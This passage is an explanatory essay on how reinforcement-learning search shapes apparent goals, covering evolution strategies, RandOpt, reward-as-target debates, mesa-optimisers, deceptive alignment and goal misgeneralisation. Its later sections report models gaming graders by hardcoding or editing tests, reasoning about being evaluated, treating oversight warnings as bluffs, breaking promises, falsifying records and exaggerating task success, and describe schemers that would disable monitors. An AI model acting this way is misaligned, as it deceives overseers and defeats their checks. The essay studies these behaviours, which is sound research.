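This supports the more surprising original claim, that about 30 random perturbations per step can improve a network with billions of parameters, but not the claim that the method beats GRPO. Ba and colleagues used different tasks, so their results don't refute the Countdown scores either.

*Continual Test-Time Learning with Evolution Strategies* (Hao, Duan and colleagues, 2026) reports weaker results. The researchers adapted the method as a baseline for a setting with no correct answers to learn from. Across four models, its average score ranged from 2.2 points below the untrained model's to 1.4 points above. This test is much harder than the one Qiu and colleagues used, but the results suggest that the method needs a trustworthy reward.

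Ba and colleagues were mainly interested in a different measure, Pass@K, the chance that at least one of K sampled responses is correct. GRPO gained more on a single try, but often at the expense of later tries. In 15 of 18 combinations of model and test, it ended up below the untrained model at both 16 and 32 tries. The evolution strategy had the higher average at 16 and 32 tries for every model. On the Llama model, averaged over six tests, the scores were:

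| | 1 try | 32 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44.1 | 78.6 |
| GRPO | 47.1 | 77.0 |
| Evolution strategy | 45.9 | 80.4 |

GRPO can narrow a model's range because raising the probability of an approach that already works most of the time lowers the probability of rarer approaches, some of which would have solved other problems. An evolution strategy compares different copies of the model. Suppose one copy solves a problem 20% of the time and another 80%. If each tries once, at least one succeeds 84% of the time, compared with 75% for two tries from a single policy with a 50% success rate. But training produces a single θ, not a population, and Ba and colleagues' proof that the advantage carries over to it holds only under certain conditions.

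Some of the extra coverage may also be worth little. GPQA, one of the six tests, is multiple choice with four options, so random guessing would score 25% on one try and over 99.9% on 32. A model that varies its guesses more will therefore look better on GPQA. MATH-500, a set of competition problems, doesn't have this flaw. After training on a harder maths dataset, another model scored 98.2% on MATH-500 at 32 tries with the evolution strategy and 96.8% with GRPO, against 98.0% before training. The evolution strategy again did better than GRPO, but the differences are small.

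Researchers also disagree about whether evolution strategies damage abilities they aren't training. Ba and colleagues mostly found those abilities intact, even though the weights had moved much further than under GRPO. They attributed an earlier report of severe forgetting to overfitting on a small training set.

### Cheaper noise

Perturbing every weight separately is expensive. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has a matrix of about 16.8 million weights, and each copy needs its own matrix of noise. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) introduced EGGROLL, which builds the noise from two thin matrices:

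E = ABᵀ / √r,

where A and B have only r columns each. With r = 1, the noise for this layer takes 8,192 random numbers. Each perturbation can then change the layer in only a very restricted way, but the update adds up many of them, and with enough copies the sum can point in any direction. EGGROLL therefore makes each sample cheaper without shrinking the space being searched.

The restriction seems to make very little difference. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, calculated that at a width of 4,096, noise with r = 1 adds 0.098% to the sampling variance, assuming that the return is roughly linear near θ. They also proposed a variant that evaluates each perturbation once instead of twice, and tested it against EGGROLL in 14 settings with models of up to 14 billion parameters. The variant did better in 11 settings and significantly worse in none.

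### Guessing and voting

In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) dropped the updates. Their method, RandOpt, makes 5,000 randomly perturbed copies of a pretrained model, scores each on 200 training problems and keeps the best 50. At test time, all 50 answer each question, and the most common answer is used as the output. The method resembles the random search used as a control in the Atari experiments, except that it starts from a pretrained model.

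Gan and Isola drew 500 random perturbations for Qwen models of several sizes and counted the copies that did at least as well as the original. On GSM8K the share rose from 0% at 0.5 billion parameters to 64% at 32 billion, and on Countdown from 8% to 60%. The high shares are a little less surprising than they look, because if performance varied smoothly with the parameters and the steps were tiny, about half of all random steps would improve any model that wasn't already at a peak. The rise with size is partly because large models can take this much noise without breaking. But the share of copies that beat the original by a clear margin, such as five percentage points, also rose with size. Most of these copies were specialists, and those that improved most on one task tended to get worse at others.

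With 50 voters, RandOpt mostly matched or beat PPO, GRPO and the evolution strategy for the same amount of training computation. That comparison mixes the effect of the training method with the effect of voting, because the PPO and GRPO models answered only once. Voting helps any model that gives varied answers. When Gan and Isola let the trained models vote too, PPO, GRPO and the evolution strategy all reached about 79% on Countdown with OLMo-3-7B. On GSM8K, voting raised the score of the smallest Qwen model, already trained with an evolution strategy, from 42.6% to 61.2% without further changes to its parameters.

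Even without voting, the single best copy out of thousands did substantially better than the original model, though on most tasks it did much worse than the 50 voters. Gan and Isola also distilled the 50 selected copies into one network by training it to imitate them. This raised the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on GSM8K from 58.8% to 74.9%, compared with 76.4% for the vote. So one network can achieve most of the gain, but only after ordinary gradient training on examples the voters produced.

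A better score does not necessarily mean better reasoning. Gan and Isola broke down the 86.7% that RandOpt scored on GSM8K with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. In 19.0% of the problems, the original model had the right number but wrote it in a format the checker rejected. In another 12.3%, the original model was wrong and RandOpt's vote was right. So about three fifths of the improvement came from formatting. Formatting also accounted for a large share of GRPO's gains.

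In July 2026, *Iterative RandOpt*, a blog post by Gan and Isola at MIT, turned the procedure into a loop that perturbs the model, selects the best copies, distils them into one network, and starts again from there. After four rounds, OLMo-3-7B scored 92.9% on GSM8K as a single model, while an evolution strategy with the same computation levelled off just below 89%. The objection about voting at test time no longer applies, because only one model is needed. However, this result covers one model on one benchmark, and the method now relies on distillation as well as random search.

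Good copies can also be common and still hard to pick out. Lžičař tested this in *Auditing Neural Thickets with Low-Rank Routes*, using the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on Countdown and choosing every candidate before looking at its test score. Searches restricted to a few fixed directions beat the selected unrestricted candidates in two of four evaluation windows and lost in the other two. Choosing candidates using the test answers, which is impossible in practice, gave stronger results, so better candidates existed but the training score didn't reliably identify them.

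### Why so few samples can be enough

For 7 billion parameters and 30 perturbations, the earlier formula gives an estimated gradient about 15,000 times as long as the true one. But noise in directions that don't affect the return, like (1, -1) in the corridor, doesn't make the policy worse. If only 20 of the 7 billion directions affected the return, about 20 pairs of episodes would be enough for a rough step.

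There is decent evidence that, to some extent, a language model's performance depends on relatively few directions in parameter space. *How Low Can You Go* (2026) reports GRPO runs in which training could adjust only a handful of numbers. With four of them, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gained 6.9 points on MATH-500. With 256 it gained 16.9, more than half of the 28.5 points it gained with 81 million. Researchers at Cognizant also found signs that only a small set of directions drives performance. When Ba and colleagues varied the population size, 16 perturbations did almost as well as 64 on models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, but not on one with 0.5 billion. If difficulty grew with the parameter count, the larger models should have been the ones that needed more perturbations.

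Even when only a few directions matter, the search works only if a short step along them improves the network. Pretraining makes this more likely. RandOpt scored close to zero at every size when it started from a network without pretraining, and it didn't improve GPT-2, an early language model with about 0.1 billion parameters.

Gan and Isola reproduced the effect in a small network that predicts the next value of a curve. They pretrained it on a mixture of lines, waves and other shapes, then drew 1,000 perturbations of its parameters and looked for copies that would continue a straight line. The copies continued the curve in many different ways, and some fitted the line well. Without pretraining, the perturbations hardly changed the output. After pretraining on lines alone, the network already continued the line almost perfectly, and the perturbations didn't improve it. Varied pretraining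 therefore allowed the perturbations to produce different behaviours, but Gan and Isola leave open whether this also explains the effect in language models.

### Choosing among behaviours that are already there

In these experiments, the search seems largely to select behaviour that pretraining has already made available. In RandOpt, picking the best of 5,000 copies takes about 12 bits of information, and picking the best 50 takes about 400. Four trainable numbers, at 32 bits each, hold at most 128 bits. None of these is enough to specify a method for solving word problems, so the method must come from the pretrained network, and the reward can only have helped to bring it out.

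The argument is weaker for a full run of GRPO or an evolution strategy. A thousand rounds with 30 copies produce 30,000 scores, and that count doesn't rule out the possibility that training builds something new. For GRPO, the Pass@K results suggest selection, since a model that solves fewer problems in 32 tries than it did before training has mostly become more consistent at what it could already do. The evolution strategy's small gains at 32 tries fit a looser version of the claim, in which the behaviour was rare in the original model but common in networks close to it.

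This evidence comes from models with at most 32 billion parameters, and mostly far fewer, on tasks whose answers are easy to score. Gan and Isola found that RandOpt's gains level off as the model and the number of guesses grow. They suspect that further gains would require searching farther from the pretrained weights, where good settings may again be rare. Near the pretrained weights, the reward is a poor guide to where a behaviour came from. If a fine-tuned model acts as if it had a purpose, that purpose may have been in the pretrained network, or in one very near it, before fine-tuning began.

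## How can a policy pursue something that is written nowhere in it?

In *Brainstorms* (1978), the philosopher Daniel Dennett repeated a programmer's complaint that a rival's chess program thought it should get its queen out early. The complaint was useful because an opponent who believed it could prepare to chase the queen around the board. But no part of the program contained such a rule. Some parts generated moves and others judged positions, and the early queen moves came from how they worked together.

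The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg described simpler cases in *Vehicles* (1984). One of his imaginary vehicles has two light sensors at the front and a separate motor for each of its two wheels. A wire connects each sensor to the motor on the opposite side, and more light makes that motor run faster. If a lamp is ahead and to the left, the left sensor receives more light, the right wheel turns faster, and the vehicle swings left until it faces the lamp. The vehicle then speeds up and runs into the lamp. Connecting each sensor to the motor on its own side makes the vehicle turn away from lamps instead.

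Reaching the lamp is an implicit goal of the first vehicle. The vehicle gets there reliably, although no separate part of it represents the lamp. Changing the two wires can make it move away from the lamp instead of toward it, but no arrangement of them would send it to the door.

### A thermostat, a table and a planner

A thermostat does less than Braitenberg's vehicle, yet its temperature setting explicitly represents a goal, so having an explicit goal doesn't require intelligence. The setting can also represent something slightly different from what the owner has in mind. If a lamp warms the sensor, a thermostat set to 20 degrees will keep the sensor at 20 and leave the room cold.

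A lookup table can guide an agent to a goal that is written nowhere in it. Suppose an agent moves around an open grid of 100 squares with an exit in the top right corner, and a table lists one move for each square. The agent reaches the exit from any square, but no entry stands for the exit. Every entry is "up" or "right", and to send the agent to the bottom left corner we would have to change them all to "down" or "left". A planner with a map and the coordinates of the exit makes the same journeys, but we can redirect it by changing those two numbers.

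We can't tell which of the two we have by watching those journeys. If we block some squares and update the map, the planner finds a way round, while the agent with the table walks into the obstacle. A bigger table could also pass this test if it had a separate set of entries for every arrangement of obstacles. But if each of the 100 squares can be open or blocked, there are about 10^30 arrangements, too many for a table to cover realistically.

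A goal-conditioned policy has an input that stands for the desired outcome, but may not use that input as a goal. For example, the corridor policy could have a second input g, which is +1 when the agent should take the coin and -1 when it should avoid it. The agent should then step right when x and g have the same sign, and left otherwise.

A single unit can't do this. Its sum is wx + vg + b, where v is the weight on g. The sum has to be positive for (x, g) = (1, 1) and (-1, -1), and negative for (1, -1) and (-1, 1). But each pair of sums adds up to 2b, which can't be both positive and negative, so the network needs another layer to follow g. If g is +1 in every training episode, v acts as a second bias, and a policy that follows g gets the same return as one that would ignore a change in it.

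### The selection argument

Why would a search that receives only scores produce policies that seem to have goals? The usual explanation has three premises:

1. Different settings of θ produce different behaviour.
2. The return depends on the behaviour.
3. The search moves θ towards settings that earned a higher return.

After enough rounds, the argument concludes, the policy will act as if it were aiming at whatever earned return in training.

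Each premise is an empirical claim about a particular training run and can be false. In some Atari games, the perturbed networks all repeated a single action, so there was no useful variation. When all eight responses in a GRPO group are wrong, they all get the same reward even though the behaviour varies. The argument also assumes that a series of improvements leads to the rewarded behaviour. In the maze whose reward led into a dead end, there was no such series for most of the methods.

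The conclusion is about behaviour, and it doesn't follow that the policy represents an aim. The expected return J(θ) depends on θ only through the probabilities that the policy gives to actions, so replacing a trained policy with a lookup table that gives the same probabilities in every situation would leave the return unchanged. If a network does represent its aim, a higher return therefore can't explain why it does so instead of merely acting in line with that aim.

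The policy a search finds also depends on where the search starts and which changes are easy to make. In the corridor, the exact gradient always points along (1, 1), so a search that follows it from (0, 0) raises w and b together and eventually reaches (1.5, 1.5), where the expected return is about 0.95. The coin-seeking policy (3, 0) and the right-going policy (0, 3) earn the same return. But with the coin on the left, the sum at (1.5, 1.5) is -1.5 + 1.5 = 0, so this policy steps right half the time and pursues neither the coin nor the right-hand side. The search reached this policy instead of the other two because of the starting point and the shape of the network, not because of a higher return.

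In a larger problem, the structure of the network might make an explicit goal more likely. An Atari policy can't have a separate entry for every possible screen, so it has to treat many screens alike, and representing a destination may be a compact way to do that. This is a decent reason to look for explicit goals in trained networks, but it depends on facts about networks that aren't part of the selection argument.

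Biological evolution is the usual comparison. Organisms varied, and the heritable variants that left more descendants became common. Bodies and behaviour came to look designed for reproduction, but hardly any organism represents the number of its descendants, let alone tries to maximise it. People want food, sex and company, which led to descendants in past environments, but many use contraception.

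The comparison with evolution has limits. Policy search sets every weight directly, but a human genome has about 3 billion letters and can't specify every connection in a brain, so much of the wiring depends on growth and learning during life. Evolution selects on the outcomes of whole lives, whereas REINFORCE gives separate credit to each action. For language models, the biggest difference is that pretraining comes first. No early animal had a concept of reproductive fitness that selection could have strengthened into a motive, but a pretrained model has learned from a lot of text about rewards, tests and graders.

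### Is the policy after reward?

Textbooks often assume that a reinforcement learning agent pursues reward. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) quotes the standard textbook, by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, which describes an agent as "always trying to increase the amount of reward it receives".

Abel and colleagues are themselves more careful about the reward hypothesis, the claim that all goals come down to maximising reward. Drawing on earlier proofs, they explain that a standard reward function can capture someone's preferences only if those preferences satisfy five axioms. One axiom requires the person to rank every pair of outcomes, even a walk on the beach and eating breakfast. Another rules out some common attitudes to risk. The axioms concern which goals a designer can express as a reward, not what a trained network pursues.

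In 2022 Alex Turner argued that reward is generally not the optimization target of agents trained with policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO. He defined a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. An agent can fit this definition without representing reward explicitly, so his claim was about what agents would choose rather than how they work internally.

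One of his examples is a robot whose trainer presses a button to reward it for putting rubbish in a bin. The update strengthens the computations that led to the reward, which were about recognising rubbish and picking it up. Suppose the robot later learns that the button causes the updates. It can then consider pressing the button itself, but it judges this option by its existing dispositions, which favour putting rubbish away. These dispositions count against pressing the button, because doing so would turn the robot into one that presses buttons and leaves the rubbish on the floor.

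Turner thought the selection argument proves too much when used to predict reward optimisers, because selecting for reward selects equally for anything that always came with reward in training. If the rewarded destination is the only red object around, for instance, the search selects just as strongly for going to red objects. He also rejected an appeal to convergence theorems, which guarantee that certain algorithms find the policy with the highest return. Those proofs assume the agent tries everything often enough, but a real robot that tried everything would soon destroy itself.

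If the robot hits the button by accident early in training, the update would favour hitting it again. Turner suggested keeping the button out of reach until the robot can foresee the effects of pressing it. That is sensible engineering advice, but it implies that the outcome depends on the training setup.

Sam Ringer made a related point, that models don't get reward. In basic policy-gradient training, only the program that updates the weights uses it. Ringer suggested thinking of reward as a way to select behaviour, which makes training more like breeding dogs than giving a dog biscuits, as people tend to imagine it.

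Readers raised several objections to Ringer's argument. One was that the breeding analogy is misleading too, because gradient descent doesn't choose freely among all policies that would score well. It can only reach a policy through nearby ones, so it may never reach a good policy surrounded by bad ones. Another was that a dog's brain doesn't get the biscuit either. The biscuit goes to the stomach, and the brain receives signals that change its connections, which is rather like updating a network's weights. On this view, dogs and networks differ less than Ringer suggested, although a dog can also remember earlier biscuits and expect another.

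Other replies were about the choice of algorithm. In many actor-critic systems, the policy and the critic share layers, so training the critic puts information about expected reward into the network that chooses actions. A system that plans with learned values uses an estimate of future reward at every move. Decision transformers, another kind of agent, take a desired return as an input. Ringer's description is accurate for a plain policy gradient but becomes less accurate as designers add parts like these.

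A response to Turner's essay proposed a narrower version of the thesis: a policy trained with current methods doesn't necessarily act to maximise the reward function. It also pointed out that researchers themselves optimise for reward when they design training methods, because they keep the methods that produce high-scoring policies across many tasks. A method developed this way may be more likely to produce reward maximisers than one built for a small experiment. I think the narrow version is hard to dispute, but experiments are needed to determine whether a particular model pursues reward.

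By 2025 language models were often cheating on tasks, and people asked Turner whether that refuted him. He replied that "reward hacking" covers two things. In specification gaming, the model finds an unintended way to satisfy the grader, such as hardcoding the answers to a program's tests. In reward optimisation, the model pursues the reward signal for its own sake, perhaps by overwriting the function that computes it. Nearly all the observed cheating was specification gaming, and he had never claimed that models wouldn't do that. He cited an Anthropic experiment that tried to lead a model step by step towards editing its own reward function, which the model did in only 8 of about 33,000 trials.

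That number is evidence against reward tampering, but weaker evidence against reward-seeking in general. Turner acknowledged that a model could choose its actions for the sake of reward without touching the reward function, and that nobody had a reliable test for this. He also withdrew a 2022 argument, which assumed that an agent's early behaviour couldn't be about reward because the agent wouldn't yet know what reward was. Language models already have the concept when reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen whatever reward-related reasoning they happen to produce. He still predicted that ordinary training wouldn't turn a model into a reward optimiser, but he thought that outcome was more likely than he had before.

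### When the search finds another search

Somebody wrote the planner in the grid. In *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), Evan Hubinger and four colleagues examined whether policy search could find a network that works like a planner. They call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for one that scores well on an objective represented inside the system. A network that training has made into an optimiser is a mesa-optimiser, or learned optimiser. By definition it has an explicit goal, unlike Braitenberg's vehicle, which isn't an optimiser.

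They argued that training is more likely to produce a search procedure when the environments are varied. In the grid with 10^30 possible arrangements of obstacles, training can cover only a tiny fraction of them, and stored responses won't help much with the rest. A search procedure also works on arrangements that weren't in training. It can be much shorter than the list of moves it replaces, so training may be more likely to produce it when the number of parameters is limited or the training method is biased towards simple solutions. The network must still be large enough to contain the procedure, and training must be able to reach it through a series of improvements, which is difficult if a half-built search is useless.

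Other conditions make a network less likely to learn to search. If the task is narrow, a few good heuristics are enough. Search takes computation, so a penalty on computation time or a network with few layers favours quick responses. Designers can also build search into the system, as in many game-playing programs, which reduces the need for the trained network to develop its own.

Hubinger and colleagues were mainly worried about which objective a learned optimiser would have. Training evaluates the objective only through the behaviour it leads to, so in the corridor "reach the coin" and "go right" would do equally well. They also described a more troubling possibility, deceptive alignment. If the optimiser has an objective that extends beyond the current episode, understands that training can change that objective, and expects training to end, it has a reason to behave as the designers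 want during training, because doing so protects its current objective.

This argument was theoretical and doesn't establish how often networks meet the definition. Finding a plan inside a network wouldn't show that the network meets it, since a network can contain a plan without searching through alternatives and comparing them against a stored objective.

### Different motives, the same training record

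Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris's behavioural selection model (2025) applies the selection argument to "cognitive patterns", their term for whatever drives a language model's actions, such as a habit, a rule of thumb or a long-term aim. The central question is which patterns lead to actions that cause training to keep those patterns, so that they still influence the model once people are using it.

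The follow-up post *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* names three kinds of policy that do well on this measure. Fitness-seekers aim to be selected, or aim for something closely tied to selection, such as reward. Schemers have some other long-term aim and try to get through training to gain more power to achieve it. Kludges are collections of narrower drives that happened to be rewarded in training, such as flattering the user or hardcoding test cases.

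All three lead to the same best-scoring behaviour in training. If cheating on a coding test raises the score, each of them leads to cheating. A motive to do what the developers intended would also survive where the intended behaviour earns the highest score, but not where cheating scores higher. The three lead to different behaviour later. A schemer that no longer needs to please anyone might disable the systems that monitor it, while a kludge would probably keep flattering users and is unlikely to carry out an elaborate new strategy.

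*Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward* distinguishes reward-seeking models that maximise reward only in the current episode from those that maximise it for a larger "self", such as all copies with the same weights. The second kind could accept less reward now to get more later, which makes it much more like a schemer.

The behavioural selection model doesn't predict which motive will prevail. The follow-up post acknowledges that it leaves out reflection, by which an AI might reconsider its own motives, and that reflection could turn out to be the main influence on them. Motives might also spread between AI systems during use, much as culture shapes human motives that genes don't fix.

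*Physics of RL* offers a toy calculation of when reward-seeking should spread. Since a model can also earn high reward without any concept of reward, the calculation sorts responses into those that reason about reward and those that don't. If p is the share that do, k their average reward and m the average reward of the others, the expected reward is

J = pk + (1 - p)m.

Each of p, k and m is the function s from the corridor example applied to an adjustable number, and training changes each number in proportion to the slope of J. Suppose p is 0.01, k is 0.8 and m is 0.4, so that reasoning about reward doubles the score but is rare. The slope for the number behind p is p(1 - p)(k - m), or about 0.004. The slope for the number behind m is (1 - p)m(1 - m), or about 0.24, which is 60 times as steep. If both are equally easy to learn, ordinary skill improves much faster at first, and the advantage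 of reasoning about reward may disappear before it becomes common.

Training on many environments favors habits that transfer between them. In this example, if a habit of reasoning about reward carried over fully from each environment to all the others, while ordinary skill didn't carry over at all, 60 environments would be enough to make the two starting speeds equal. Likewise, in the simulations in *Physics of RL*, the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the training must be before it takes over. The model makes strong assumptions, such as that responses divide cleanly into two kinds, and the post proposes experiments to check them. The model is useful because it shows that a pattern's success depends on how often it appears at the start and how well it transfers, as well as on how high it scores.

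### Testing for reward-seeking

OpenAI's o3, released in 2025, gave researchers an unusual chance to study this. The model writes out a chain of thought before it answers, and OpenAI saved versions of it from a stretch of training aimed only at capabilities, before any safety training. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a post OpenAI published in March 2026, Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya counted how often the chain of thought discussed grading, rewards or monitoring that was not part of the task's scenario.

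Such reasoning, or metagaming, increased during training, both on ordinary engineering tasks and on alignment tests, which check whether the model behaves as its developers intend. On the alignment tests, the share of samples in which the model remarked that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. Longer reasoning didn't explain the change, since metagaming also rose in a test where the length stayed about the same. Incentives also mattered. In one test, the model's discussion of being evaluated increased over training when the researchers told it that a high score would block its deployment, but not when they said a low score would.

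Counting remarks about graders shows that the model can represent a grader, but not that the grader determines what the model does. In one of the tests, the model's reasoning about oversight and reward grew much more extensive, while its rate of misbehaviour ended close to where it started. A drop in these remarks is also hard to interpret. On a test that tempts the model to falsify records, metagaming fell from 54.9% at the late checkpoint to 2.7% in the released o3, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have become honest for good reasons, or it may have stopped writing such reasoning down. The researchers said they couldn't yet tell which.

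*A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* describes a more direct test. The prompt included an instruction about which number to output and a hint that disobeying it by outputting an odd number would earn reward. The late checkpoint followed the hint more often than the early one or the released o3. It did so even when the researchers encoded the hint in a notoriously unreadable programming language, so it would do a lot of work to find out what the grader would reward. Warnings that people would review any such response reduced the behaviour but didn't eliminate it, and the model sometimes reasoned that the warning was a bluff.

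This sets reward against an instruction, which ordinary tasks don't do. However, a conspicuous hint in a prompt may look like part of a puzzle, and the researchers described the results as tricky to interpret. A commenter thought the model was probably after reward in the current episode, because a schemer would have hidden such obvious misbehaviour. One of the researchers replied that looking misaligned had so far had no bad consequences for the model in training, and that a schemer could have learned to pursue reward without thinking about its longer-term aim. The researcher thought nobody could tell which it was.

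To avoid hints in the prompt, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed what the model had learned about its grader. They fine-tuned two copies of the same checkpoint on thousands of invented documents, including memos, news articles and transcripts. In one set, the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in the Python language, and users prefer ordinary loops. In the other set the preferences are reversed. The documents describe the preferences but never show a model acting on them. Both copies then write code for prompts that don't mention any of this. If R is the share of programs with comprehensions, the measure is

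R(grader for, users against) - R(grader against, users for).

A positive difference means that the model's code follows the grader more than the users.

The experiment includes a second party because simpler versions failed. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership, after learning only that European law favoured comprehensions, reasoned that the leadership would want to comply with the law, so it used comprehensions too. Putting the two parties in conflict rules out that explanation.

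Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models they had trained to please a known party. It usually identified the right party, but the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests. They attribute this to weak training of that model, though a bias in the method is also possible. A constant bias would matter less when comparing checkpoints of o3, where they used the same documents throughout.

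Across four checkpoints and 14 coding tests, o3 became more likely during training to side with the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. Its preferences among the other parties changed much less. The researchers then applied the method to honesty, using a test in which the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain editing tool, and then can't finish the task without it.

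| Checkpoint | Promise broken: grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Promise broken: grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint already broke the promise at nearly the 87% rate before any of this fine-tuning, so the documents mainly made a difference when they described a grader that rewards honesty. Still, the model could keep its promise, and whether it did depended heavily on what it had learned about the grader, even though some authority wanted honesty in both conditions. A second test, on falsifying records, gave a similar result.

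The method also picked out models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained separately to cheat on coding tests. On short Python tasks, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 86 percentage points for a cheating version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and 33 for the original. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the shift was 15 points after such training and 2 before. The models had cheated by editing test files, and the documents never mentioned this, so a narrow habit of editing those files can't easily explain the results.

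These experiments can distinguish a model that follows the grader from one that follows users or developers. But as Højmark and colleagues acknowledge, they can't show whether a model values the grader's approval for its own sake or uses it to protect some other aim. They also don't settle Turner's prediction, because a model that breaks its promise also completes the task and so never has to choose between the task and the reward. The o3 results come from a single training run, before safety training, and the fine-tuning may have changed more than the model's beliefs.

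Evidence from activations bears more directly on whether a goal is explicit. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on its model Claude Fable 5, in which researchers found an internal representation of the grader and pushed the model's activations away from it. The model's behaviour changed and its reward in training fell. A representation of the grader that changes behaviour when altered meets much of the definition of an explicit goal representation. But a model could need information about its grader to pursue a different goal, just as a student needs to know the exam format whatever she wants the degree for.

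There is also a dispute about how flexible this behaviour is in everyday use. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* distinguishes reflexes instilled by reward from flexible pursuit of reward. Its example is Claude Opus, which tends to exaggerate how well a task went. A user can easily get it to agree that exaggeration isn't wanted, but it goes on exaggerating. A model trying to satisfy the user, or even to satisfy a gullible judge, would have reason to stop. Schoen objected that the experiments show models adapting to what they believe the grader wants. This was accepted, with the reply that the behaviour depends on context and that a model can do both. A model may track its grader closely on a coding test and still have habits from training that are no longer rewarded.

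## Can a policy's goal be worked out from what it does or says?

In the corridor example, the settings (w, b) = (4, 0), (0, 4) and (2, 2) produce the same behavior in training, where the coin is always on the right. Their behavior differs only when the coin is on the left.

| Setting (w, b) | Steps right, coin on the right | Steps right, coin on the left | Behaviour across both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
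| (4, 0) | 0.982 | 0.018 | goes to the coin |
| (0, 4) | 0.982 | 0.982 | goes right |
| (2, 2) | 0.982 | 0.5 | no consistent destination |

The training reward determines only the sum w + b, which is 4 in each case. The policy's behaviour when the coin is on the left depends on the difference w - b, which comes from the starting point and chance. Following the exact gradient takes the policy from (2, -2) to (4, 0), from (-2, 2) to (0, 4), and from (0, 0) to (2, 2). With an evolution strategy, noisy returns also make w - b drift at random. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses the term goal-environment ambiguity for this situation, in which two goals produce the same behaviour in training but not outside it.

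The starting point may be the result of earlier training. Suppose the researcher first trains the policy with the coin always on the left. The policy then earns the reward with probability s(w - b), so training raises w - b and leaves w + b unchanged, taking the policy from (0, 0) to (2, -2). If the researcher then moves the coin to the right and trains again, the policy ends at (4, 0) and goes to the coin on either side. A policy trained only with the coin on the right ends at (2, 2). Both policies finish the same final stage with the same return, so someone who knows only about that stage can't predict what they will do when the coin moves.

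### A coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used it for the best-known experiment on this problem, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a network with PPO on 100,000 randomly generated levels for 200 million steps, with only the screen image as input. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin, which also ended the episode. In every training level the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

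The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged enemies and cleared obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to reach an unintended outcome.

The agent might behave this way because it learned to go right, or because it learned to go to the tall wall that was always beside the coin in training. To find out which, the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times, and each time it went straight through and kept moving right.

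The critic's estimates of future reward for 950 screen images were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. In a typical run through the permeable wall, its estimate peaked just before the agent reached the wall, while the actor carried on to the right. The actor and critic had learned different things although they shared most of their layers and had trained on the same reward, so even a readable critic can be a poor guide to what the policy will do.

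The agent's success rate would also have been a poor guide to its goal. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and tested a standard agent on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, but a crude policy that randomly alternated between moving right, right and up, and right and down got it in 55.50%, because coins are often on the way. The researchers think the trained agent's small advantage could easily come from avoiding monsters and not getting stuck. In one level, the coin was in plain view behind the agent, which kept jumping against the right-hand wall.

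Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) also reproduced the effect in *Goal Misgeneralization*. Their companion site has videos of an agent that goes to the end of the level instead of picking up the coin, though they describe the videos as cherry-picked.

Langosco and colleagues found similar behaviour in other games. A mouse trained in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner still went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Researchers have since studied the inside of a network trained this way. Another agent, trained to reach a yellow diagonal line, chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time.

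In a third game, the agent earned points for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Chests were twice as common as keys in training, so collecting every key helped the agent score more points. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect keys it didn't need. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed the keys it was already carrying.

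### Wrong goal or lack of skill?

An agent that scores badly in a new situation may be unable to cope with it, or may be skilfully pursuing the wrong goal. Shah and colleagues compared these two kinds of failure in an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in an order it didn't know. During training, a bot visited the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck in one place. When they paired it with a bot that always took a wrong order, it followed skilfully and collected more and more negative reward. Its inputs included its past reward, so it had the information it needed to stop. This makes it hard to describe the agent as seeking reward.

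Shah and colleagues count a failure as goal misgeneralisation only if the agent is able to achieve the intended goal in the new situation, and its behaviour there fits another goal that also fits its training. They treat an agent as able to do something if a little further training or prompting would bring that ability out. Their definition doesn't require the agent to represent a goal internally, so (0, 4) would count. It is able to get the coin on the left, since a little training there would change its behaviour.

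Langosco and colleagues proposed a more formal test, which compares two explanations of a path. Either an agent headed for some goal with occasional mistakes, or a device followed fixed rules that link what is directly in front of it to a move. The test averages the path's probability over many possible goals, then over many possible devices, and determines which average is higher.

They tried this on a 20-by-20 grid. For paths that led reliably to the wrong square, the agent explanation gave them a probability about 8 million times as high as the device explanation did. For paths that wandered at random until they met a memorised route, the device explanation was better. The test separated a wrong goal from a lack of skill, although the researchers had generated these paths by simple rules instead of taking them from trained networks. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes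 impractical in larger environments.

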